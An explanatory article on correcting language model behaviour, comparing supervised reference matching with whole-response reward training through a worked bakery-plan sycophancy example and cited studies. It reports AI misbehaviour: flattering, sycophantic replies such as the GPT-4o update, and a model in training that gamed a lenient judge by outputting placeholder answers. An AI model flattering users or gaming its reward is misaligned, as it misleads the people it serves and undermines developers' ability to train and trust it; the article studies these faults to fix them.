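# Correcting a language model's behaviour: scoring whole responses versus matching reference responses

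## What are the two training objectives?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Its developers can change its behaviour after its initial training, often to correct a fault. Suppose a user shows a model a business plan for a bakery. The plan lists one month's rent as the rent for the whole year, so a business that would lose money appears to make a profit. The model replies that the plan is thorough and exciting, and wishes the user luck.

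A developer who wants to correct this has two broad options. One is to write a good response to the prompt, one that points out the rent, and train the model to reproduce it. The other is to let the model write its own responses, score each complete response for how desirable it is, and train the model to raise the average score.

Researchers call the bakery defect sycophancy, and it is common in deployed systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, so OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a case close to the bakery one, in which the updated model told users who asked about a risky business idea that they were right. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses to moral-reasoning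 tasks and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but in only 1.3% of Claude's responses to economics exam questions. Most of the praise was for the user's output or conclusions, as in the bakery case, and little was for the user's character or effort.

Free-form generation is open-ended text output, such as a response to a business plan, where many different responses are acceptable. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORGE* that earlier methods for repairing networks with formal guarantees had been shown to work only on classification and similarly constrained tasks, whereas open text generation has no unique correct output.

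### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens already written. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the response. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same prompt can yield different responses.

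The probability of a complete response y of n tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If the first three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model opens with those three tokens 18% of the time. Multiplying all the token probabilities in the same way gives the probability of any whole response, so a model amounts to a probability distribution over whole responses. This view is useful in the bakery example because no single token in the flattering reply, such as "thorough", is at fault. The reply's problem is that it never mentions the rent.

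The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the large set of numbers that its initial training produced. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. π0 denotes the model before any correction.

Now suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the starting model can give only five responses to the bakery plan.

| Response to the plan | Starting probability | True desirability |
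|---|---|---|
| Praise that omits the error | 0.60 | 0 |
| The error explained plainly | 0.25 | 1 |
| The error explained as a list | 0.10 | 1 |
| An insult that omits the error | 0.04 | 0 |
| An expert's reference, which explains the error in an unfamiliar style | 0.01 | 1 |

Weighting each desirability by its probability and adding the results gives 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.36. This average is the model's expected desirability, which in this example equals the chance that the user learns about the rent. The example is drastically simplified, because a real model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts. Even a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has an overall probability of about one in 28,000.

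Fine-tuning shifts probability between the rows, and KL divergence measures how far it has shifted. For each response one takes the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

The distance from the starting model is measured in nats and is zero when the probabilities have not changed. Shifting 0.10 of probability from the praise to the plain explanation raises expected desirability to 0.46 and moves the model only 0.027 nats. A model that always gave the plain explanation would be 1.39 nats from the starting model. The distance would rise to 4.61 nats if it always gave the expert's reference, because the starting model hardly ever writes that text.

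### The two formulas

Reference matching, which practitioners usually call supervised fine-tuning, takes one given text y∗ for the prompt (the reference response) and minimises

−log π(y∗|x)

For the expert's reference this loss starts at −ln 0.01 = 4.61. It reaches zero only if the model writes that text every time. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, training can work token by token:

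−log π(y∗|x) = −[log π(y∗₁|x) + log π(y∗₂|x, y∗₁) + …]

Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference's next token, given the reference's earlier tokens rather than what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing.

The alternative needs a desirability function D(x, y), which is any rule that gives a number to a complete response y to a prompt x. It can be a program, a classifier or a second model with written instructions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) contains instructions of that last kind which would serve for the bakery. They ask a judge model for a verdict of true or false on sycophancy, and they count "avoiding honest negative feedback on flawed work" as a sign of it. They also make an exception for users who have asked for a cheerleader, which shows why D has to take account of the prompt as well as the response. (Here true means sycophantic, so D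 would give such a response 0.) Training then maximises

E[D(x, y)] = Σ π(y|x) D(x, y), with y sampled from π

averaged over a set of prompts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, state both objectives and use them one after the other on a small model learning arithmetic puzzles. The two stages needed different data. The reference-matching stage used 2,048 prompts, each with a written solution, while the scored stage used 1,024 prompts without solutions and a rule that checked whether the final answer was right. They also judged their models mainly by the average score on fresh prompts. This average estimates expected desirability, which can be used to evaluate any model, including one that never trained on it.

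The choice of objective would matter much less if a prompt had exactly one acceptable response. D would be 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else, so expected desirability would equal π(y∗|x). Both objectives would then increase that probability, with reference matching using its logarithm. The objectives differ more when several responses are acceptable. In the bakery table, expected desirability is 1 however the probability is divided among the three explanations. Reference matching is optimal only when the expert's text has all the probability, and it gives the plain explanation no more credit than the insult.

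The average describes a single typical response, as *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) stresses, but some systems draw several responses and return the one with the highest score. With four draws from the starting model and a perfect scorer, the bakery user would learn about the rent 83% of the time without any training. A more serious limitation is that nobody can compute the table's last column. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish what a user finds acceptable from the reward that stands in for it, and they note that developers typically do not know how to measure acceptability. Any score a computer produces is a proxy score in this sense.

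Partly for that reason, developers seldom maximise the average alone. The objective in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) subtracts from the reward a multiple of the model's KL divergence from its state just after supervised fine-tuning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for this penalty, which is to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward and from losing its fluency.

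### From translation scores to standard practice

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues made a case for scoring whole outputs in 2015, before today's chatbots, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to write news headlines, translate German and caption images, and found two faults in the word-by-word training that was then standard. The first, which they named exposure bias, is that the network learns to predict each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has only its own earlier words. Because training doesn't expose it to its own mistakes, errors can accumulate. The second is that the loss measures next-word prediction, while people judge the finished output by a different measure.

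Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE scores directly as rewards. BLEU, used for translation and captions, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. ROUGE, used for headlines, is here the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that appear in the output. Starting from an untrained network failed, because random choices among ten thousand words almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, therefore began with ordinary reference matching. It then used the reward for the last two or three words of each sentence, then for a longer stretch, until the reward applied to the whole sentence.

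The scores rose on all three tasks: from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines, from 17.74 to 20.73 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for captions. However, the headline model trained on ROUGE did worse on BLEU, a closely related score for the same task. It scored 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the network trained by reference matching alone.

Stahlberg (2019), reviewing later work in *Neural Machine Translation*, reports that stronger translation systems were difficult to improve in this way, and that in one case human evaluation did not confirm the gains in BLEU. This is less surprising given that BLEU still rewards similarity to a reference translation.

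Whole-response rewards have nonetheless become a standard part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains on such rewards, a central component of modern training pipelines. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes one such method, GRPO, and its variants as widely adopted. Companies mostly use both objectives in turn. OpenAI first fine-tunes on ideal responses from humans or existing models, then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. After the GPT-4o episode, it applied the second step to flattery by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

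### Three choices that run together

Switching from matching reference responses to scoring responses for sycophancy changes several things at once, so it is easy to attribute the result to the wrong change.

Training objectives can differ in three ways. They can reward likeness to a particular text or a property such as mentioning the rent. They can judge single tokens, whole responses, or something in between, such as the intermediate steps of a solution, for which process reward models give partial credit. They can also train the model on references from another writer, human or machine, or on responses sampled from the current model, which is called on-policy training.

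These choices can be made separately, and the 2015 experiments already included methods that mixed them. Data as Demonstrator, which Ranzato and colleagues compared with their own method, sometimes feeds the network its own previous word instead of the correct one. This reduces exposure bias, but the target is still the reference's next word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. MIXER scores the network's own finished sentence, but with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure similarity to a reference.

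| Method | What earns credit | Unit judged | Whose text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | Likeness to a reference | Token | Another writer's |
| Data as Demonstrator | Likeness to a reference | Token | A mixture |
| MIXER with BLEU or ROUGE | Likeness to a reference | Whole response | Mostly the model's own by the end |
| Expected desirability | A property | Whole response | The model's own |

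The label "sequence-level", common in this literature, does not identify which method someone is using. It fits MIXER and expected desirability, and in a sense it also fits reference matching, whose loss, −log π(y∗|x), is the negative log-probability of the whole reference. The column on units sets reference matching apart because this loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, and training can compute each term without knowing how the model's own response would have ended. By contrast, whether a reply to the bakery plan mentions the rent is usually clear only once the reply is complete.

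## Why does matching one reference response correct behaviour poorly?

Suppose the developer trains the bakery model on the expert's reference. After some training, the probability of that text has risen from 0.01 to 0.10. The loss, −log π(y∗|x), has halved from 4.61 to 2.30 nats, and a plot of the loss would show steady progress.

Whether users are better off depends on how the probabilities of the other four responses change, and the loss has no term for those responses. The third column below shows one way these probabilities could have changed.

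| Response to the plan | Before | After | If the other four had shrunk in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that omits the error | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| The error explained plainly | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| The error explained as a list | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| An insult that omits the error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The expert's reference | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss (nats) | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
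| Expected desirability | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Expected desirability has fallen from 0.36 to 0.31, so fewer users now learn about the rent. If the other four responses had each lost the same fraction of their probability, it would have risen to 0.42, as the last column shows. The loss is 2.30 in both cases. It would be 2.30 however the remaining 0.90 was divided, whether all of it went to responses that mention the rent or none of it did.

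Training on a good response could make flattery more common. Suppose the praise and the reference both open by thanking the user for sharing the plan. Training on the reference's first sentence raises the probability of that opening from 0.61 to 0.75. The two texts diverge only later, and the model still continues with praise in 87% of the responses that open this way. Explanations that begin with the rent become less likely.

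These numbers are illustrative. If training reduced the loss to zero, the model would tell everyone who submitted this exact plan about the rent. But the developer also wants it to catch the error in a florist's plan, and reciting one text about a bakery doesn't achieve that.

The same thing happens with single tokens. At each step a model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss for each logit as p − 1 for the reference's token and p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it pushes the reference token's logit up and the other tokens' logits down, each of those in proportion to its token's probability. If the reference has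 "error" where the model gives "mistake" a probability of 0.3 and "profit" 0.1, training pushes "mistake" down three times as hard as "profit", even though "mistake" would also have been a good word.

Some evidence that this matters comes from model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) observe that the standard loss can fall because the target's logit rises or because the competing logits drop, and that it keeps rewarding a higher probability long after the target is likely enough. They made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. With LocFT-BF, a strong fine-tuning method, the model scored 99.8% on the edited facts but kept its earlier predictions on only 1.9% of unrelated prompts.

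Jeong and colleagues replaced the standard loss with one that stops raising the target's probability once it reaches 0.85 and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Success on the edited facts stayed at 99.7%, while the share of unrelated predictions that were unchanged rose to 44.8%, so more than half still changed. On the edited prompts, the distribution over the other tokens moved by a KL divergence of 0.15, compared with 8.97 for LocFT-BF. The edits carried over to rephrased prompts less often with the new loss (47% against 56%), though with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new loss did better on both rephrased prompts and unrelated predictions. As in the bakery table, two models with almost the same score on the target differed greatly in their other predictions.

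### Equal weight for every token

Reference matching sums the token losses with equal weights, so a token's contribution depends only on the probability the model gives it. Suppose the expert's reference contains the sentence "The bakery does not make a profit." If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.5, its response could mislead the user about whether the bakery makes a profit. If it gives "bakery" a probability of 0.5 because "business" is equally likely, the user would not be misled by either word. Each of these uncertainties adds the same 0.69 nats to the loss.

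The imbalance grows with length, because ordinary words far outnumber decisive ones. If every token in a 200-token reference starts at a probability of 0.90, raising 199 of them to 0.92 lowers the total loss by 4.4 nats. If the probability of the remaining token, "not", drops from 0.90 to 0.10, the loss rises by only 2.2 nats. The total loss has still improved, even though the model now omits the "not" nine times in ten when it reaches that point.

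Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this objection for large language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They pointed out that maximising the likelihood of human-written text does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. They added that it rewards a model for imitating every human text in the training data, including poor ones, and that quality can suffer when the model has to continue from its own words.

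One experiment used Reddit posts and the summaries their posters had written. Some models learned only to reproduce those summaries, while others started the same way and then trained on a score that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. Labellers preferred summaries from a scored model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to match the references, 43% of the time.

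The scored models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training to length for models with 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers also rated summaries on several qualities, and the scored models improved most in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary contains. The flattering reply to the bakery plan also leaves out important information.

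Labellers gave a perfect overall rating to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to match references, 23% of the posters' own summaries and 45% of those from the scored model. By this measure, the reference-matching model wrote almost as well as the people it imitated, but those people were not especially good at writing summaries. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from weighting errors differently, because the scored models also used new human judgements and trained on their own text.

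### Teacher forcing and the model's own words

Suppose the model predicts the right token 97% of the time under teacher forcing, where it is given the reference's earlier tokens. If its errors are independent, the chance of it generating a 50-token reference exactly without those tokens is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. For 200 tokens, the chance is about 0.2%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. One wrong word can make the next more likely to be wrong, or the model may recover. A free-form response can also depart from the expert's wording and still explain the rent. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that, in teacher forcing, the software supplies the complete correct answer in advance and reads off all the predictions in a single pass. The score therefore doesn't measure what happens after the model departs from the reference.

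In the bakery case, a model might begin "What an exciting plan". If the expert's reference contains no such words, training on it doesn't show the model how to move from that opening to discussing the rent.

Researchers who edit facts in models have measured how far the two kinds of score diverge, because their field commonly tested edits under teacher forcing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three existing collections. They used six editing methods to teach models the answers to questions the models had got wrong, starting each edit from a fresh copy, and tested the edited models in two ways.

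On the field's usual test, edits to the three models in the study had an average success rate of 95.6%. When the edited models had to write their own answers and a second model judged them, the average was 38.9%. Both tests used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. Success rates in the second test varied widely between editing methods. On Llama-2-7b-chat, where the average was 38.5%, a method called FT-M succeeded 61.1% of the time and one called GRACE only 1.2%, although both had scored at least 98% on the usual test.

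The drop should not be attributed entirely to teacher forcing, because the more realistic test also added instructions to the prompt, let the model decide when to stop and replaced a count of matching tokens with a judge's verdict. Yang and colleagues therefore varied these features separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. The table gives success rates with instructions in the prompt.

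| What changed | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reference's earlier tokens to the model's own (token match) | 94% → 80% | 93% → 85% | 91% → 79% | 41% → 4% | 84% → 59% |
| From the reference's length to the model's own stopping point (judge's verdict) | 75% → 53% | 78% → 56% | 70% → 53% | 0% → 0% | 48% → 11% |

For every method except GRACE, the second change lowered the score more than the first. Many of the edited models gave the right answer and then followed it with errors or repetition. For the question of when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the reference answer was "April 1st". One edited model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd, which passes if the software cuts the output after two words. Another correctly named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name.

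So accumulated errors were a smaller problem here than one might expect from the exposure bias that Ranzato and colleagues describe. But these answers were only a few words long, and errors have much more room to build up in a reply to a business plan. The stopping problem also matters in free-form text, because a model hasn't helped the user if it mentions the rent and then assures them that the profit is safe.

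The gap persists in newer work. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) applied edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another and tested the model after the last edit. On MQuAKE, a set of facts with follow-up questions, the model edited with AlphaEdit, the strongest existing method they tried, scored 0.912 under teacher forcing and 0.604 when it wrote freely. On ZsRE, it scored 0.882 and 0.538. Its accuracy on MQuAKE questions that required combining an edited fact with others was only 0.079.

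Jung and colleagues narrowed the MQuAKE gap to 0.937 against 0.830 by adding a second loss to the usual one. It compares pairs of whole responses to prompts unrelated to the edits and favours the response in each pair that people or models preferred. This result fits the idea that training needs to target whole responses separately, but the method also trains again on earlier edits and restricts how the weights can change, so the improvement may have other causes.

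Even the ranking of methods can depend on the test. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits to GPT-J in three ways. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first of four methods, at 0.866, on a common measure that checks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. It ranked last, at 0.312, on teacher-forced token accuracy, and third, at 0.462, when the model wrote its own text.

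Free writing is harder to mark, though. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that searching the output for the expected answer produced false successes, and more of them in longer text. Asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, one model rambled about his career and eventually stated that he was born in Rome. The software found "Rome" and counted the answer as correct. Scores for free writing are closer than teacher-forced scores to what a user would experience, but they also contain errors.

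### Reference matching written as a reward

Another fault becomes visible when both training rules have the same form. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. To raise the expected value of a reward r(x, y), training follows

∇E[r] = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

which holds because ∇π equals π ∇log π. Researchers call this the policy gradient. In practice they estimate it by sampling responses from the model and weighting each one's contribution by its reward.

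Reference matching follows ∇log π(y∗|x), which involves no sampling. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turn it into a sum over all responses by multiplying and dividing by π(y|x):

∇log π(y∗|x) = Σ π(y|x) × [1(y = y∗) / π(y|x)] × ∇log π(y|x)

Here 1(y = y∗) is 1 if the response is the reference and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term takes the place of the reward, so reference matching is a policy gradient in which an exact copy of the reference gets a reward of 1 divided by its probability and every other response gets 0. The expert's reference starts with a probability of 0.01, so its reward is initially 100. A reference with a probability of 0.25 would get a reward of 4.

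Wu and colleagues argue that this division makes gradients excessively large for improbable references, so that training becomes unstable and the model overfits. The algebra is correct, but a model that writes the reference once in a hundred samples would receive the reward of 100 only that often, so the reward and the probability cancel. Standard fine-tuning therefore gives every reference a weight of exactly 1, as *InfoSFT* (2026) sets out. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive the size of the gradient on a reference token's logit as 1 − p. This is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.75 for one with probability 0.25, a much smaller difference than between the corresponding rewards of 100 and 4.

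Reference matching gives a reference full influence even if the model would hardly ever write it. If a developer instead used the policy gradient with a plain reward of 1 for an exact copy, such a reference would have hardly any influence.

Wu and colleagues cancel the division by multiplying the loss for each reference token by the model's current probability for that token. They treat the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The change, which they call reward rectification, takes one line of code. They named the resulting method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) and tested it mainly on mathematics, using 100,000 problems with worked solutions.

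The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average accuracy of 15.92% on five mathematics tests before training, 18.01% after standard fine-tuning and 31.58% after DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, standard fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. DFT also produced higher average accuracy than standard fine-tuning for the other four models, though the difference was small for LLaMA-3.2-3B (4.65% with DFT and 3.24% with standard fine-tuning). On HumanEval, a programming test, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

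These gains are large, but they support the derivation less than they seem to, because the version that produced them departs from it. The derivation uses the probability of the whole response. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, as the formula prescribes, average accuracy was 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. They explain, plausibly, that these probabilities are so small that the loss carries almost no signal.

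Li and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that weighting by probability helps when the model is already good at the task. They compared the standard loss with one that maximises the plain probability of each token, which is essentially equivalent to DFT. In mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, the plain-probability loss scored 36.51% and the standard loss 22.67%. The standard loss scored 38.16% when it ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, so the benefit in mathematics seems to come largely from not training on improbable tokens. In medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles unlike anything in the initial training data, where the average was about 0.01, the standard loss did better.

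Wu and colleagues report a similar limit. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce a model's existing predictions.

This is a problem for correcting flattery. The bakery model tends to praise, so the words in the expert's text that turn from courtesy to the rent are likely to be among those to which it gives the lowest probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* derives the target probability that each loss sets for a reference token. The target is always 1 under the standard loss, but under the probability-weighted loss it is 2p − p² for a token with probability p, so a token at 0.01 has a target of about 0.02. The remedy would therefore barely raise the probability of the words most needed for the correction.

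Probability weighting has nonetheless become popular. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls the plain-probability loss "recently popularized" and tests it alongside the standard loss. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT approximates the reward objective more closely than standard fine-tuning does, but finds that the model drifts further and further from its starting distribution during training.

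*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) puts several other weightings into one formula. Focal loss gives more weight to improbable tokens, DFT gives more weight to probable ones, and TrimSFT bases the weight on the gap between the reference token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. All three weights depend only on the model's own predictions. A "not" and a synonym would receive the same weight if the model's predictions were the same for both, so none of these schemes can distinguish important errors from trivial ones.

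### How many references, and whose

So far each prompt has had a single reference, which is common in practice but not essential to the method. Suppose the developer collects many responses to the bakery plan from a group of writers, and let q(y) be the share of the group that would write y. The average loss is then

−Σ q(y) log π(y|x) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

where H(q), the entropy of q, measures how varied the writers are and does not depend on the model. The loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals q. With enough references, then, likelihood training moves the model towards the writers' own distribution. If some writers explain the error plainly and others use a list, the model learns to do both. If every writer mentions the rent, its expected desirability approaches 1. If one writer in ten misses the error, the model will learn to miss it about one time in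 ten, which is the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues noted in imitating poor demonstrations.

This suggests that using only one reference is part of the problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measuring its performance on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Training on a reward for correct answers raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem improved mathematics performance about as much but did worse on the other tasks.

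The comparison was uneven, however, because the reward method had drawn eight responses to each problem, while fine-tuning had used one. Hou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on as many correct solutions as the reward method had produced, about 39,000, and most of the gap on the other tasks disappeared. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of responses, fine-tuning caught up. They suggest that the wrong solutions helped because many of their intermediate steps were right.

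They also used a model to sort the additional solutions by method. The solutions used 138 methods in total, and the larger training sets covered more of the rare ones. As the sets grew, fine-tuned models used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. This is close to the first fault in the bakery table, because one text poorly represents a varied set of acceptable ones and more texts represent it better.

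The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, solutions from a version of the same model that had already trained on the reward worked better outside mathematics than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best training set took 70% from the first source and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With the full number of responses, a 90% to 10% mixture did best and outperformed reward training. Some individual scores may exaggerate the difference in reasoning ability. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model that learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1, which is worse than random guessing, so it probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

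Other experiments suggest that the choice of text matters separately from the loss. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that training on text with high reward scores made small models worse at mathematics under both the standard loss and DFT, and attributes the harm mainly to the data. Wu and colleagues used the standard loss to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct solutions it had written itself, and it reached 23.97% accuracy, compared with 18.01% when trained on solutions from the original dataset. Training on unfamiliar text may also have side effects such as forgetting and a change of style.

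These results weaken the case against reference matching, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. But Hou and colleagues built their one-solution training sets by sampling up to 128 solutions to each problem and keeping a correct one, and the best solutions for training came from a model that reward training had already improved. To do the same for business plans, a developer would need either several good writers for every plan or a way to recognise which of the model's own responses mention the rent.

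## How can a whole response be scored?

To correct the bakery model with a score, the developer needs a rule D(x, y) that gives high numbers to replies that explain the rent and low numbers to the rest. Developers can choose from several kinds of rule, and each tends to produce a different kind of error.

### Classifiers and programs

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. To build one for toxicity, developers ask people to label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, then train a small model to predict the labels. For each response, the classifier returns the probability p that it is toxic, so 1 − p can serve as the desirability score. Labelling the comments is most of the work, because a small classifier scores a response in a fraction of a second.

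Classifiers often misjudge text containing a harmless word that appeared mainly in abusive training comments. They may also rate a sentence as toxic when it quotes an insult to object to it, and miss contempt that is politely worded. Even a perfect toxicity classifier would help little in the bakery example. It would give the insult 0 and the other four responses 1, so the starting model would average 0.96, although only 36% of its users learn about the rent.

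A program can score a response by applying a fixed rule to its text, such as a word limit or, in mathematics, a check that the final answer equals the known one. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model write short Python functions that check a response's length and formatting. Such programs take very little computation to run, and anyone can read the rule. But they can score a response wrongly when the rule doesn't capture what the response means. For example, if a reply should warn the user that the rent is more than their plan allows, a check for the word "rent" would pass a reply that congratulates the user on the low rent, and would fail one that says the lease costs twelve times what the plan allows.

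### Reward models fitted to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a number. A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number r for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs in which someone has marked the preferred response, and the usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

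P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the plain explanation of the rent a score of 1.5 and the praise 0.4. The difference is 1.1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the explanation 75% of the time. If a labeller chooses the explanation, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the labeller chooses the praise, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and training narrows the gap between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

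The reward model learns which responses labellers chose, whatever their reasons. If 60% of them preferred the praise to the explanation, the best-fitting model would score the praise 0.41 higher, and training on that score would make flattery more common.

Length can also influence the choice. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 prompts for which users of a public website had compared two chatbot responses. Two strong reward models picked the response users preferred 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second). A rule that always picked the longer response matched their preference 65.1% of the time.

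Training a reward model takes many comparisons, and using one takes extra computation because a large model has to read every response. The reward model in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 80,000 comparisons. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each training step took 8.3% longer with an 8-billion-parameter reward model than with random rewards, and 0.7% longer when a program did the scoring.

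### Judges with a written rubric

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the response and written instructions, such as the sycophancy instructions in *EUDAIMONIA*. In the bakery example, the developer could ask the judge whether the reply points out that the plan counts only one month's rent. This method requires no training data, and the developer can change the standard by editing a sentence in the instructions.

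In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied rubrics to about 545,000 open-ended science questions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a list of criteria for each question, 14.5 on average, and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about archosaurs, the group that includes birds and crocodiles, one essential criterion is that the response says they have a four-chambered heart, and one pitfall is claiming that crocodiles have only three chambers.

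A small model, Qwen3-4B, then gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each item and on the final answer. Training sampled eight responses per question, so an average question required about 124 verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also tried a judge that gave each response one verdict by comparing its final answer with a reference. An early version accepted responses whose final answer was only a placeholder, the word "ANSWER" with a dollar sign, and the model in training soon produced little except these placeholders. In one published example, about crustacean larvae, the judge's written analysis quoted a full and correct answer that did not appear in the text it was checking.

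An instruction to reject placeholders did not remove the other errors. One was a false zero, a low score for a good response. The question asked for the medical definition of a leiomyoma, and the response correctly defined it as a benign growth of smooth muscle cells. The judge failed it for leaving out details that the reference included, such as where these growths usually occur.

Chen and colleagues also give an example of a bad response that received a high score. The reference listed four conditions that a low haemoglobin level may indicate, and the judge passed a response that covered only one of them. However, that response named iron deficiency and vitamin B12 deficiency, which do lower haemoglobin. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the reference was meant to be a complete list, which a written rubric would have to specify.

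### Probes of the model's activations

Checking facts takes a judge an especially large amount of work, because it may need to search the web for every claim. A probe is a small classifier that avoids this work. Instead of words, it takes as input a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, wrote long answers about subjects such as biology and law. One probe located the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimated the probability that each claim was false. When that probability was high, the researchers prompted Gemma again to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes then scored the result, one for retractions and one for corrections.

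Prasad and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label examples using web search, then trained the probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. With the probes scoring responses, the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had scored every response.

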